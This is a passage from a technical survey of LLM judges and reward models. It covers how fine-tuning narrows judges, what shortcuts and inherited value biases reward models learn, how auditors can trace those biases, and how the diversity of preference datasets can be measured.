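| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

When each judge was evaluated on its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, while JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about three points of GPT-4 and PandaLM trailed it by seven. On other judges' tests, scores fell most when the format changed. Prometheus scored 24.6 per cent on JudgeLM's test when it had to compare two answers in one prompt, but 54.2 per cent when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. The format therefore accounted for about half of its 58-point deficit to JudgeLM. A judge could do well on another judge's test when the format stayed the same, as Auto-J did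 when it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

All four judges were trained on single exchanges, and they scored 49 to 55 per cent on multi-turn dialogue. JudgeLM was two points behind GPT-4 on its own test set but 18 points behind on multi-turn dialogue. Huang and colleagues did not test the base models before judge training, so it is unclear how much of this weakness came from the training and how much was already there.

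They attribute this to fine-tuning on one task, which they say turned each language model into a "task-specific classifier" that maps a familiar input to a familiar set of verdicts. To support this, they trained a real classifier, DeBERTaV3-large, on the same data. Although it is about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge, it scored 81.3 per cent on JudgeLM's test and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the inputs there exceeded its length limit. The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped following instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not reason before the verdict when prompted to, and Auto-J and Prometheus scored about the same on toxicity and factual accuracy whether or not the prompt included the standard.

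The small classifier may also have succeeded because the home tests required little general ability. Its success shows that those tests can't distinguish a broad judge from a narrow one, but not that the larger judges had lost any ability. The evidence on including worked examples in the prompt is mixed. Huang and colleagues write that such examples greatly improved the commercial models, but on PandaLM's test they lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8 to 64.9 per cent.

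Their remedy is a cascade. The fine-tuned judge evaluates every pair, and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half on which that judge is least certain. They measure uncertainty from the probabilities p that the judge gives to each possible next token:

uncertainty = average of −Σ p log p over the tokens of the verdict

They then subtract the base model's uncertainty on the same text to isolate the confidence that came from judge training. Across four tests, JudgeLM averaged 69.7 per cent, GPT-4 78.9 per cent, and the cascade 77.5 per cent at half the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3 per cent, so the uncertainty measure added about three points. A cascade can't catch the small judge's errors when its uncertainty is low, and the cases sent to GPT-4 are subject to GPT-4's blind spots.

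### Judges trained on many formats

Later work shows that training a judge need not make it this narrow. Yu and colleagues varied the roles, criteria and output styles in their judging instructions, and mixed in one general chat example for every four judging examples. Their 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7 per cent on RewardBench, against 87.0 per cent for the standard chat version of the same model, and the two performed about equally well on chat benchmarks. So a judge can keep its general abilities, but these results do not show how well it handles an unfamiliar verdict format.

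*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges trained from the same base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. Both trained on the same six datasets, in which the judge sees one image and answers a yes-or-no question. On a safety test in that familiar format, the supervised judge scored 89.5 and the reinforcement-learning judge 85.2. On a test that asked which of two images was safer, a format neither had trained on, the supervised judge scored 49.4 and the reinforcement-learning judge 82.2. The untrained base model scored 73.1 on the same test, so training had clearly damaged the supervised judge's performance there. The reinforcement-learning judge also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, so the result doesn't show whether the algorithm or the reasoning protected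 it.

FARE (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*) is the largest multi-format effort among these. Its 2.5 million training examples cover five formats: comparing two responses, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a single response. In each round of training, the judge writes four verdicts per example, the developers keep a correct one, and the judge trains on it. The table compares the 20-billion-parameter version with its base model and GPT-5.

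| Task | Base model (gpt-oss-20B) | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers to hard questions (JudgeBench) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| Comparing decisions about using tools (When2Call) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Finding the wrong step (ProcessBench) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Checking against a reference (VerifyBench-Hard) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B improved on its base model in every format tested, so learning one format did not visibly harm another. It matched GPT-5 at finding wrong steps but scored 20 points lower on JudgeBench, where knowing the format can't make up for not knowing the answer. The training data included every format in the table, so the results don't show whether training on five formats prepares a judge for a sixth.

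Training a judge in several formats also doesn't guarantee that its verdicts will agree. It may give answer A a higher score than answer B, yet choose B when comparing the two. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained with an extra reward for giving consistent verdicts on the same material in both formats. A developer who needs only single scores has less reason to add comparisons. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) treats adding them as a trade-off, because training on comparisons gives the judge more information about the criterion but can increase its error on single scores.

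## What a judge relies on where its data is silent

A reward model scores every response, even one unlike anything in its training pairs, and the score doesn't show whether the labels support it. Where they don't, the model relies on shortcuts, which are features such as length that were associated with the preferred response in training, and on preferences the base model already had. In the linear example, the judge's final weight on length came partly from its starting point and partly from its training pairs. These two parts are harder to separate in a neural network.

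### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit a training pair either by learning a rule that also covers other pairs or by memorising that one. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova distinguished the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. They trained many judges and calculated for each pair

counterfactual memorisation = average P when the pair was in the training data − average P when it was not

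where P is the probability that a judge gives to the response the person preferred. Suppose P averages 0.95 among judges that trained on the pair and 0.30 among the others. The difference is 0.65, so the rest of the dataset did not teach the judges to get this pair right. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 scores only 0.02, because a rule learned from other pairs already covers it. A pair with 0.40 and 0.38 also scores 0.02, although the judges got it wrong both times, so the researchers analysed the two averages as well as the difference.

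They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, on 25 random subsets of PRISM (57,900 pairs) and 25 of the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). Each pair was missing from five of its dataset's 25 subsets. They included or left out all of a person's pairs together, so a judge could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to an unseen one. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass over the data, but they trained for three because they wanted to observe memorisation. The judges' final accuracy was 63 per cent on PRISM and 69 per cent on Community Alignment.

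To find out which pairs the judges memorised, the researchers described every response by 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' records of who wrote and who judged each response. They then used a small neural network to predict the three quantities for each pair from these features, and identified which features mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

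Much of the judges' memorisation was of pairs where the person had a strong preference. PRISM participants scored each response from 1 to 100, and the wider the gap between two scores, the higher P was if the pair had been in training. For unseen pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. The researchers call this a misallocation, since a judge should handle clear-cut pairs with general rules and save memorisation for close calls. They suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the judge widens the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. The loss they used for PRISM also included a term that depends on the person's margin, which may have contributed. The Community Alignment runs had no such term and showed a similar pattern, but that dataset contains no scores, so the researchers had to estimate margins from prompts that several people had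 answered.

The judges also learned to recognise which model wrote each response. In PRISM, the identity of the generator was the strongest influence on memorisation. The judges never saw the 21 generators' names, but their average scores ranked the generators much as the participants' scores did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a usually popular generator lost to an unpopular one, the judges did much worse on the pair unless they had trained on it. Favouring the usually popular generator is a reasonable strategy within PRISM, but it doesn't help when one model wrote both responses, and it may mislead a judge about a new model whose style resembles a weak one's.

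One model wrote nearly all the responses in Community Alignment, so the judges could not use this shortcut there and had to memorise the choices of participants with at most a secondary education instead. The researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics. Almost everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education, and the researchers conclude that the judges had learned an artefact of recruitment. Their data can't confirm this, because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely. The judges would show the same pattern if people in this group wanted different answers from everyone else.

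The judges relied too heavily on length and compliance when they evaluated unseen pairs. Differences in length and complexity affected their predictions more for these pairs than for pairs in the training data. They tended to get a pair right without having seen it if the person had preferred the longer response, but only after memorising it if the person had preferred the shorter one. They also tended to get a pair right only after memorising it if the person had preferred a refusal or, in PRISM, a response with a disclaimer. In the PRISM pairs that the judges memorised most often, the preferred response was very short, sometimes a single word.

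Sycophancy features, by contrast, had little influence overall, and the judges did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question.

These judges were small and not very accurate, and most leading reward models have at least eight times as many parameters. As a check, the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs. The estimates for individual pairs correlated strongly with the earlier ones, the same groups of features mattered most, and the larger model memorised slightly more. The researchers do not extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. They also updated only about 2 per cent of the parameters, which usually leads to less memorisation than updating all of them. The Shapley values measure associations, so they can't prove that a judge used a particular feature.

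### From imbalanced pairs to biased verdicts

If shortcuts come from the training pairs, imbalances in those pairs should predict a judge's biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

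The team then tested the judges on pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten and would have similar side effects from rewriting. For each feature, three people compared each of 100 such pairs. Across the five features, the judges disagreed with the human majority 39 per cent of the time. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the judges' choices and −0.12 with people's.

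However, the size of an imbalance in the training data did not predict the size of the error. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon, and the judges strongly favoured it, but they disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of the structure pairs because people liked the structured versions too. The judges disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, although the imbalance there was slight. A correlation in the training data may therefore reflect a real preference, and even a weak correlation can lead to a strong bias. In ordinary pairs, answers with technical vocabulary may also be more expert, and a judge could learn to reward the vocabulary alone.

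Imbalances in these pairs also can't explain every bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as judges, the models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it at close to the human rate. Further training on pairs that contradict a shortcut reduced the errors on jargon and vagueness, which is the best evidence that the pairs do matter.

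Efforts to remove a shortcut can also create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct answer of either 171 or 477 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to prevent a preference for length, picked it less often when it was long. All five also favoured a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

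Larger judges also seem to favour particular generators. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, compared reward models' scores with human votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The site's ratings imply a win rate for any two generators, and a judge's scores on the same generators' answers imply another. Their mismatch measure is

mismatch = |judge's win rate − human win rate| / max(human win rate, 1 − human win rate)

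If people prefer each of two generators half the time and the judge picks the first in 80 per cent of cases, the mismatch is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Between a preference-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across five reward models. The generators that judges overrated had all gone through preference optimisation. They may have learned to produce features that reward models overvalue, in which case the judges are responding to those features and not to the generator itself. The measure also assumes that Arena win rates apply to a different set of prompts, and Arena voters have their own biases.

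### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked judges questions that have no right answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used exhaustive token search, in which the judge scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete response and the scores are then ranked. This always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer and doesn't require a generator to write candidates. In earlier work, the same group found that a Gemma-based judge scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although one developer had trained both on the same preference data.

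To measure the difference more broadly, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. Instead of the full vocabulary, they scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had sorted into agency (achieving individual goals, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "friends"). They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

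For the best thing, Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based judges did, and Gemma-based judges ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, so the judges were not just responding to familiar words. The effect was medium-sized and only relative, since even Llama-based judges had more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3) in their top ten when ranking all the tokens that the two vocabularies share. Gemma-based judges averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

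The same difference appeared in the language models before they were made into judges. When ranking words by probability in answers to the positive questions, Llama 3.2 3B placed agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma placed communion words higher than Llama did. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, much as DPO does with a model before and after training. The plain log ratio of two probabilities is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

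score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is their average, 0.3, times their log ratio, 1.61, which gives 0.48. If they are one in a billion and one in a million, the log ratio is much larger, at 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to grow with model size.

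### How much preference data it takes

The ten public judges differed in training data and methods as well as base model, so the researchers also trained their own judges from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used identical settings and the same preference pairs for both models, either 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, another collection. They saved a copy of each judge every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on each copy.

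With the Skywork data, the gap between the two judges narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. Both judges moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raising its scores for words like "families". With Unified Feedback, the gap shrank as the number of preference pairs increased, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs.

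That figure comes from one judge per base model at each dataset size and from two value dimensions, so it is not a general threshold. A judge based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its bias did not shrink on the Skywork data, and its gap from the Llama-based judge remained even with 106,000 pairs. Two public judges still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

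It is not known how a base model's values carry over to a reward model. The reward model's new head has no preferences before training, so the bias must come from how the base model represents words and ideas. Training on preference pairs then attaches scores to those representations.

One-word answers are a narrow test. People rarely ask for them, and some questions can't be answered in one word. Real pairs of responses also differ in accuracy, detail and tone as well as values, so a modest preference for communion might decide only close cases. Because the base models split text into tokens differently, some of the analyses are limited to words that are a single token in both vocabularies. The group had earlier searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers are still much shorter than a paragraph of advice. A natural next test would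 have the Llama-based and Gemma-based judges compare full answers that differ mainly in whether they stress independence or relationships.

### How an auditor could tell the two sources apart

An auditor who finds that a judge overrates some feature can't tell from its scores whether the bias came from the preference data or the base model. The most direct test is to train judges on every combination of two base models and two datasets. The bias is a shortcut learned from the preference data if it changes only with the dataset, and inherited if it changes only with the base model. A bias that appears in only one combination comes from an interaction between the dataset and the base model.

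The judges in Fein and colleagues' study cover three of the four combinations. The table shows how often each judge sided with a user's wrong answer to a question the judge otherwise got right. It also shows the rank correlation between the confidence level the judge rewarded ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether the judge could identify the correct answer.

| Base model | Preference training | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
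|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork V2 | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork V2 | 24% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 58% | 0.27 |

Changing the preference training shifted how often the judge sided with the user by 27 points, while changing the base model shifted it by 7. For confidence, changing the base model made a difference of 0.17, and changing the preference training made a difference of 0.08. This suggests that deference to users came mainly from preference training, while the judges' handling of confidence depended more on the base model. The comparison is rough because there is only one judge per combination, the two developers' methods differed in more than their data, and each judge's rate covers a different set of questions.

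Retraining takes a lot of compute, but an auditor with access to the training run has options that take less. They can test the base model for the same preference before any preference training, as Christian and colleagues did with word probabilities. They can also compare copies of the judge saved during training. An inherited bias should be present in the earliest copies, while a shortcut should strengthen as training goes on. This comparison is not enough on its own, since the Qwen-based judge's inherited preference did not fade. With access to the preference pairs, the auditor can also count how often the suspect feature went with the preferred response, then retrain on a subset in which it did so half the time. If the bias remains, the base model is the more likely source.

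AI-written labels blur the distinction between a dataset's influence and a language model's, because the model's preferences can enter through the dataset. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences Gemma gave while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to give it a positive weight. An auditor who swapped datasets would correctly trace this bias to the labels, but would need to compare those labels with human ones to learn that the bias came from the AI annotator.

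Someone outside the company may have only the finished judge, but they can still look for biases by rewriting responses one feature at a time. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of this search by proposing explanations for a judge's scores and keeping those that pass a counterfactual check. From 50 pairs scored by one Mistral-based judge, it found six suspect preferences, including those for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. This method doesn't show where the judge learned these preferences.

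It would be easier to find out what a judge relies on if the judge were built for inspection. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary web text. This is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They then froze the autoencoder and learned one weight per feature from preference pairs. The judge's score is the weighted sum of the active features, so an auditor can list what contributed to it. One feature, for example, responds to calculations and programming and has a positive weight. In principle, the features come from the base model and the weights from the preference data, but preference training also changed the layers that feed the autoencoder, so the two are not cleanly separated. The descriptions of the features are also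 GPT-4o's interpretations.

Finding a bias is also easier than confirming its removal. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty during RLHF shortened a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither change happened without the penalty. The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the policy towards another shortcut, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. It recommends using the corrected judge to optimise a policy or pick the best of its many responses, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections it reviews reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to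 another shortcut.

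## Measuring the diversity of a preference dataset

A developer can check whether a preference dataset is varied enough by measuring the variety of its prompts, its responses, or the differences between the two responses in each pair, or by testing the behaviour of judges trained on it. These methods can give different results, because a dataset may have prompts on a thousand topics while the responses in every pair differ in the same way.

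| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or entropy | A category for each pair, such as its language | An effective number of categories | How far apart the categories are, and how the two responses differ |
| Vendi score | The similarity of every item to every other | An effective number of distinct items | Any difference the chosen similarity doesn't capture |
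| Condition number | The covariance matrix of the items' embeddings | The ratio of the largest spread to the smallest | Everything between the two extremes |
| Training tests | Labelled pairs and a base model | Accuracy with fewer, noisier or more contrasting pairs | Which contrasts are missing |
| Connectivity | Training pairs, test responses and a class of possible judges | How well the pairs cover the worst-covered direction | Whether people care about that direction |
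| Feature discovery | Embedding differences, then labels | Features in words, with their effect on preferences | Features that embeddings don't encode, such as correctness |

### Counts and effective numbers

Descriptions of datasets usually report counts, such as 14 languages or 21 generators. A count gives a language with ten pairs the same weight as one with ten thousand. Shannon entropy also takes account of the share p of each category, and its exponential is an effective number of categories:

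H = −Σ p log p, effective number = e^H

HelpSteer3-Preference has pairs in 14 languages, but about 80 per cent are in English. If the other 13 languages have equal shares, the effective number of languages is 2.8. Community Alignment has only five languages, with 34 per cent of comparisons in English. If the other four have equal shares, its effective number is 4.7.

The same formula can measure the diversity of topics, generators and annotators, and the results can differ widely within one dataset. UltraFeedback, for example, has 17 generators but only one annotator, GPT-4.

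Entropy treats French and Italian as if they were as different as French and Hindi. It also describes only one property at a time. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response in a dataset and a smaller model wrote every rejected one, the effective number of generators is 2, the maximum for two generators. Yet a judge could fit every label by recognising GPT-4o's style. To detect this, a developer has to calculate how uncertain the label remains once it is known which model wrote each response. In this dataset, that uncertainty is zero.

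### The Vendi score

Categories are hard to define for free text, so many measures start from embeddings. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to items without categories. The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. The similarities between all n items form a matrix K, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues λ of K/n:

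Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Take four items that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs.

K/4 = ¼ × [1 1 0 0; 1 1 0 0; 0 0 1 1; 0 0 1 1]

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2, which matches the number of distinct items. If the similarity between the two pairs rises from 0 to 0.5, the eigenvalues become ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score falls to 1.75.

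The average dissimilarity between items is a more common measure than the Vendi score, but it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. When the number of equally common, completely distinct groups goes from 10 to 20, average dissimilarity rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. However, a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of items, and it may keep rising as the sample grows, so scores from samples of different sizes may not be comparable. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) proposes a truncated version to address this and tests it on images.

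### Prompts and response differences

The choice of which items to compare affects a diversity measurement more than the choice of formula. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each on a different topic, and the prompts have no similarity to one another. The prompts would have a Vendi score of 1,000 even if the two responses in every pair differed only in length.

Suppose the items are instead the response differences d, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. Every d points along the length direction, forwards or backwards depending on which response comes first, so each similarity is 1 or −1. K/n then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and the score is 1. Whatever the annotators choose, we can learn only about their preference on length from their labels.

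Real embeddings would give a somewhat higher score, because a longer answer about volcanoes adds details about volcanoes, which also move its embedding in a direction specific to that topic. If length accounts for 90 per cent of each squared difference and topic-specific details for the rest, all the similarities are 0.9 in absolute value. The score is then 2.8 for 1,000 pairs and 3.5 for 10,000, although the extra pairs contain no new kind of contrast.

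*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) discounts the prompts another way, by separating the variety they cause from the variety a model adds. In one simulation, when the model produced more kinds of output for the same group of prompts, the conditional score rose from 1.55 to 2.46, while a companion score for dependence on the prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.42. A developer could use the conditional score to check whether generators vary their answers to each prompt, though it doesn't show how the answers differ.

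The Vendi score of response differences is closely related to coverage. When the similarity is an inner product, K/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the average of d dᵀ, which is the information matrix H without its p(1 − p) weights. In the worked example with correctness and length, the first 100 pairs all have d = (1, 1), so their Vendi score is 1. Adding the 20 pairs with d = (1, −1) raises it to 1.57. The score would be the same if the 20 extra pairs had been informative about a different question, so it doesn't measure whether the dataset covers the comparisons a judge will make in use.

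The condition number is the largest of these eigenvalues divided by the smallest, so a smaller number means a more even spread. It is infinite for the first 100 pairs and 5 for all 120. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, a method for generating preference data, compared datasets using the condition number of the covariance matrix of 500 sampled examples. If the embeddings have more than 500 dimensions, a sample of that size always has no variation in some directions, so the ratio is infinite without some adjustment. The ratio also stays the same if every difference shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

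*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) uses the term differently. Its "condition number" describes how much reward parameters vary between annotators, so readers need to check what a reported number measures.

How much a preference dataset varies along each preference direction is more informative about its diversity than the number of directions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) treats each eigenvector of the covariance matrix as a separate preference direction, which gives 4,096 directions for Llama-3.1-8B. Any dataset would give the same number, because it depends on the size of the model's embeddings. The eigenvalues measure how much the data varies along each direction.

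### How well embedding measures track diversity

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They divided diversity into three components: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each, changing only that component, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. One set of sequences used simulated points, and the other used sentences from Wikipedia, with article topics as categories.

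Six measures, including the Vendi score, were close to perfect on the simulated points, but none was that accurate on real sentences. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its structure, did best on the sentences. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

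No measure responded to only one component of diversity, so a higher score could mean more topics, a more even mix of topics, or topics that are further apart.

The results also depended on the embedding model. With one trained to represent writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic. A developer who wants to know whether responses vary in values or factual accuracy therefore needs an embedding that represents those properties, and ordinary sentence embeddings may not. The benchmark used single sentences, so the rankings might also change for responses several paragraphs long.

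### Training judges to measure a dataset

Another approach is to train reward models on a dataset and observe how they behave. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from LMArena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They used base models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters and proposed three measures.

The first, effective sample size, is measured by training on subsets of increasing size. On held-out pairs from the same source, more data generally helped, and SafeRLHF gained the most, at 2.4 to 4.7 per cent per doubling. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was best on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. A dataset's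 content thus mattered more than its size, as the algebra of coverage predicts.

Shen and colleagues measured noise invariance by reversing a random share of the training labels and checking how much accuracy each reward model kept. The table shows the share kept with 30 per cent of labels reversed.

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
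| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMArena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The judge kept most of its accuracy because random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, reversing 30 per cent of the labels at random leaves A preferred in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the labels. The judge still ranks A first, but with less confidence. In the experiment, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

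Noise invariance is a poor guide to diversity. A dataset that repeats one contrast thousands of times should tolerate noise well because the errors average out, while a judge could easily fail to learn a contrast that appears in only 20 noisy pairs. The percentage of accuracy retained also overstates noise tolerance when accuracy was low to begin with. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so a judge that scores 65 per cent without noise would retain about 77 per cent of its accuracy even if noise kept it from learning anything.

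The third measure, information content, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a pair's two responses. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and compared training on them with training on a random sample of the same size. The high-information pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

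One possible reason is that this measure shows how much two responses differ but not in what way. The 1,000 pairs that differ only in length could all count as high-information. Two otherwise identical answers that name different South African presidents could fall above the threshold, although that pair would isolate correctness.

### Describing the contrasts in words

A developer can know that a dataset's effective number of contrasts is 12 without knowing what those contrasts are. Movva and colleagues developed their method to name them, and applied it to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a set of Reddit replies with users' votes, SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 preference data.

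The method embeds both responses in a pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. Additional features were mostly redundant and harder to interpret.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and uses only the description to judge which response has more of the feature. The researchers keep a description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. The remaining features are the dataset's measurable preferences, which a developer can list before paying for any labels.

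The last step uses the labels to fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature affects the chance that annotators choose a response, holding the difference in length constant. Features with a clear effect are the expressed preferences.

Movva and colleagues checked how much the features capture by predicting the labels from them and calculating the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.766, so a handful of readable features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also retained 84 per cent of the improvement available from the full embeddings, which suggests that most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from information the embeddings lack.

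Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, but the method never used these explanations. A language model found that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for four random inactive features.

### What the datasets contain

Although annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, the responses in the two datasets vary in different ways. In PRISM, responses to questions about abortion or religion differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic or declines. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly consistent and the responses differ in content. For example, one response may recommend luxury options and another budget options, or one may suggest practical steps and another a change of mindset. The likely cause is negatively correlated sampling,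 which Community Alignment used and PRISM did not.

The table lists some of the expressed preferences. The last column is the change in win rate, in percentage points, when a response has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | How often it occurs | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
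| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | 15% | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |

LMArena and HH-RLHF train a judge toward conflicting preferences. LMArena's voters strongly disfavour refusals, and in the pairs where this feature is strongest, the refusal was usually the right response to a toxic request. HH-RLHF's annotators disfavour responses that go along with violent or illegal requests. Similarly, jokes and informality make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often merge such datasets to gain variety. The merged data may score higher on any diversity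 measure based on prompts or responses, but its labels partly cancel out, and the judge may learn a compromise that neither group of annotators wanted.

The sustainability result shows how a judge could learn a bias from reasonable labels. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A judge trained on these pairs might still penalise responses that discuss sustainability when a user asks about sustainable travel.

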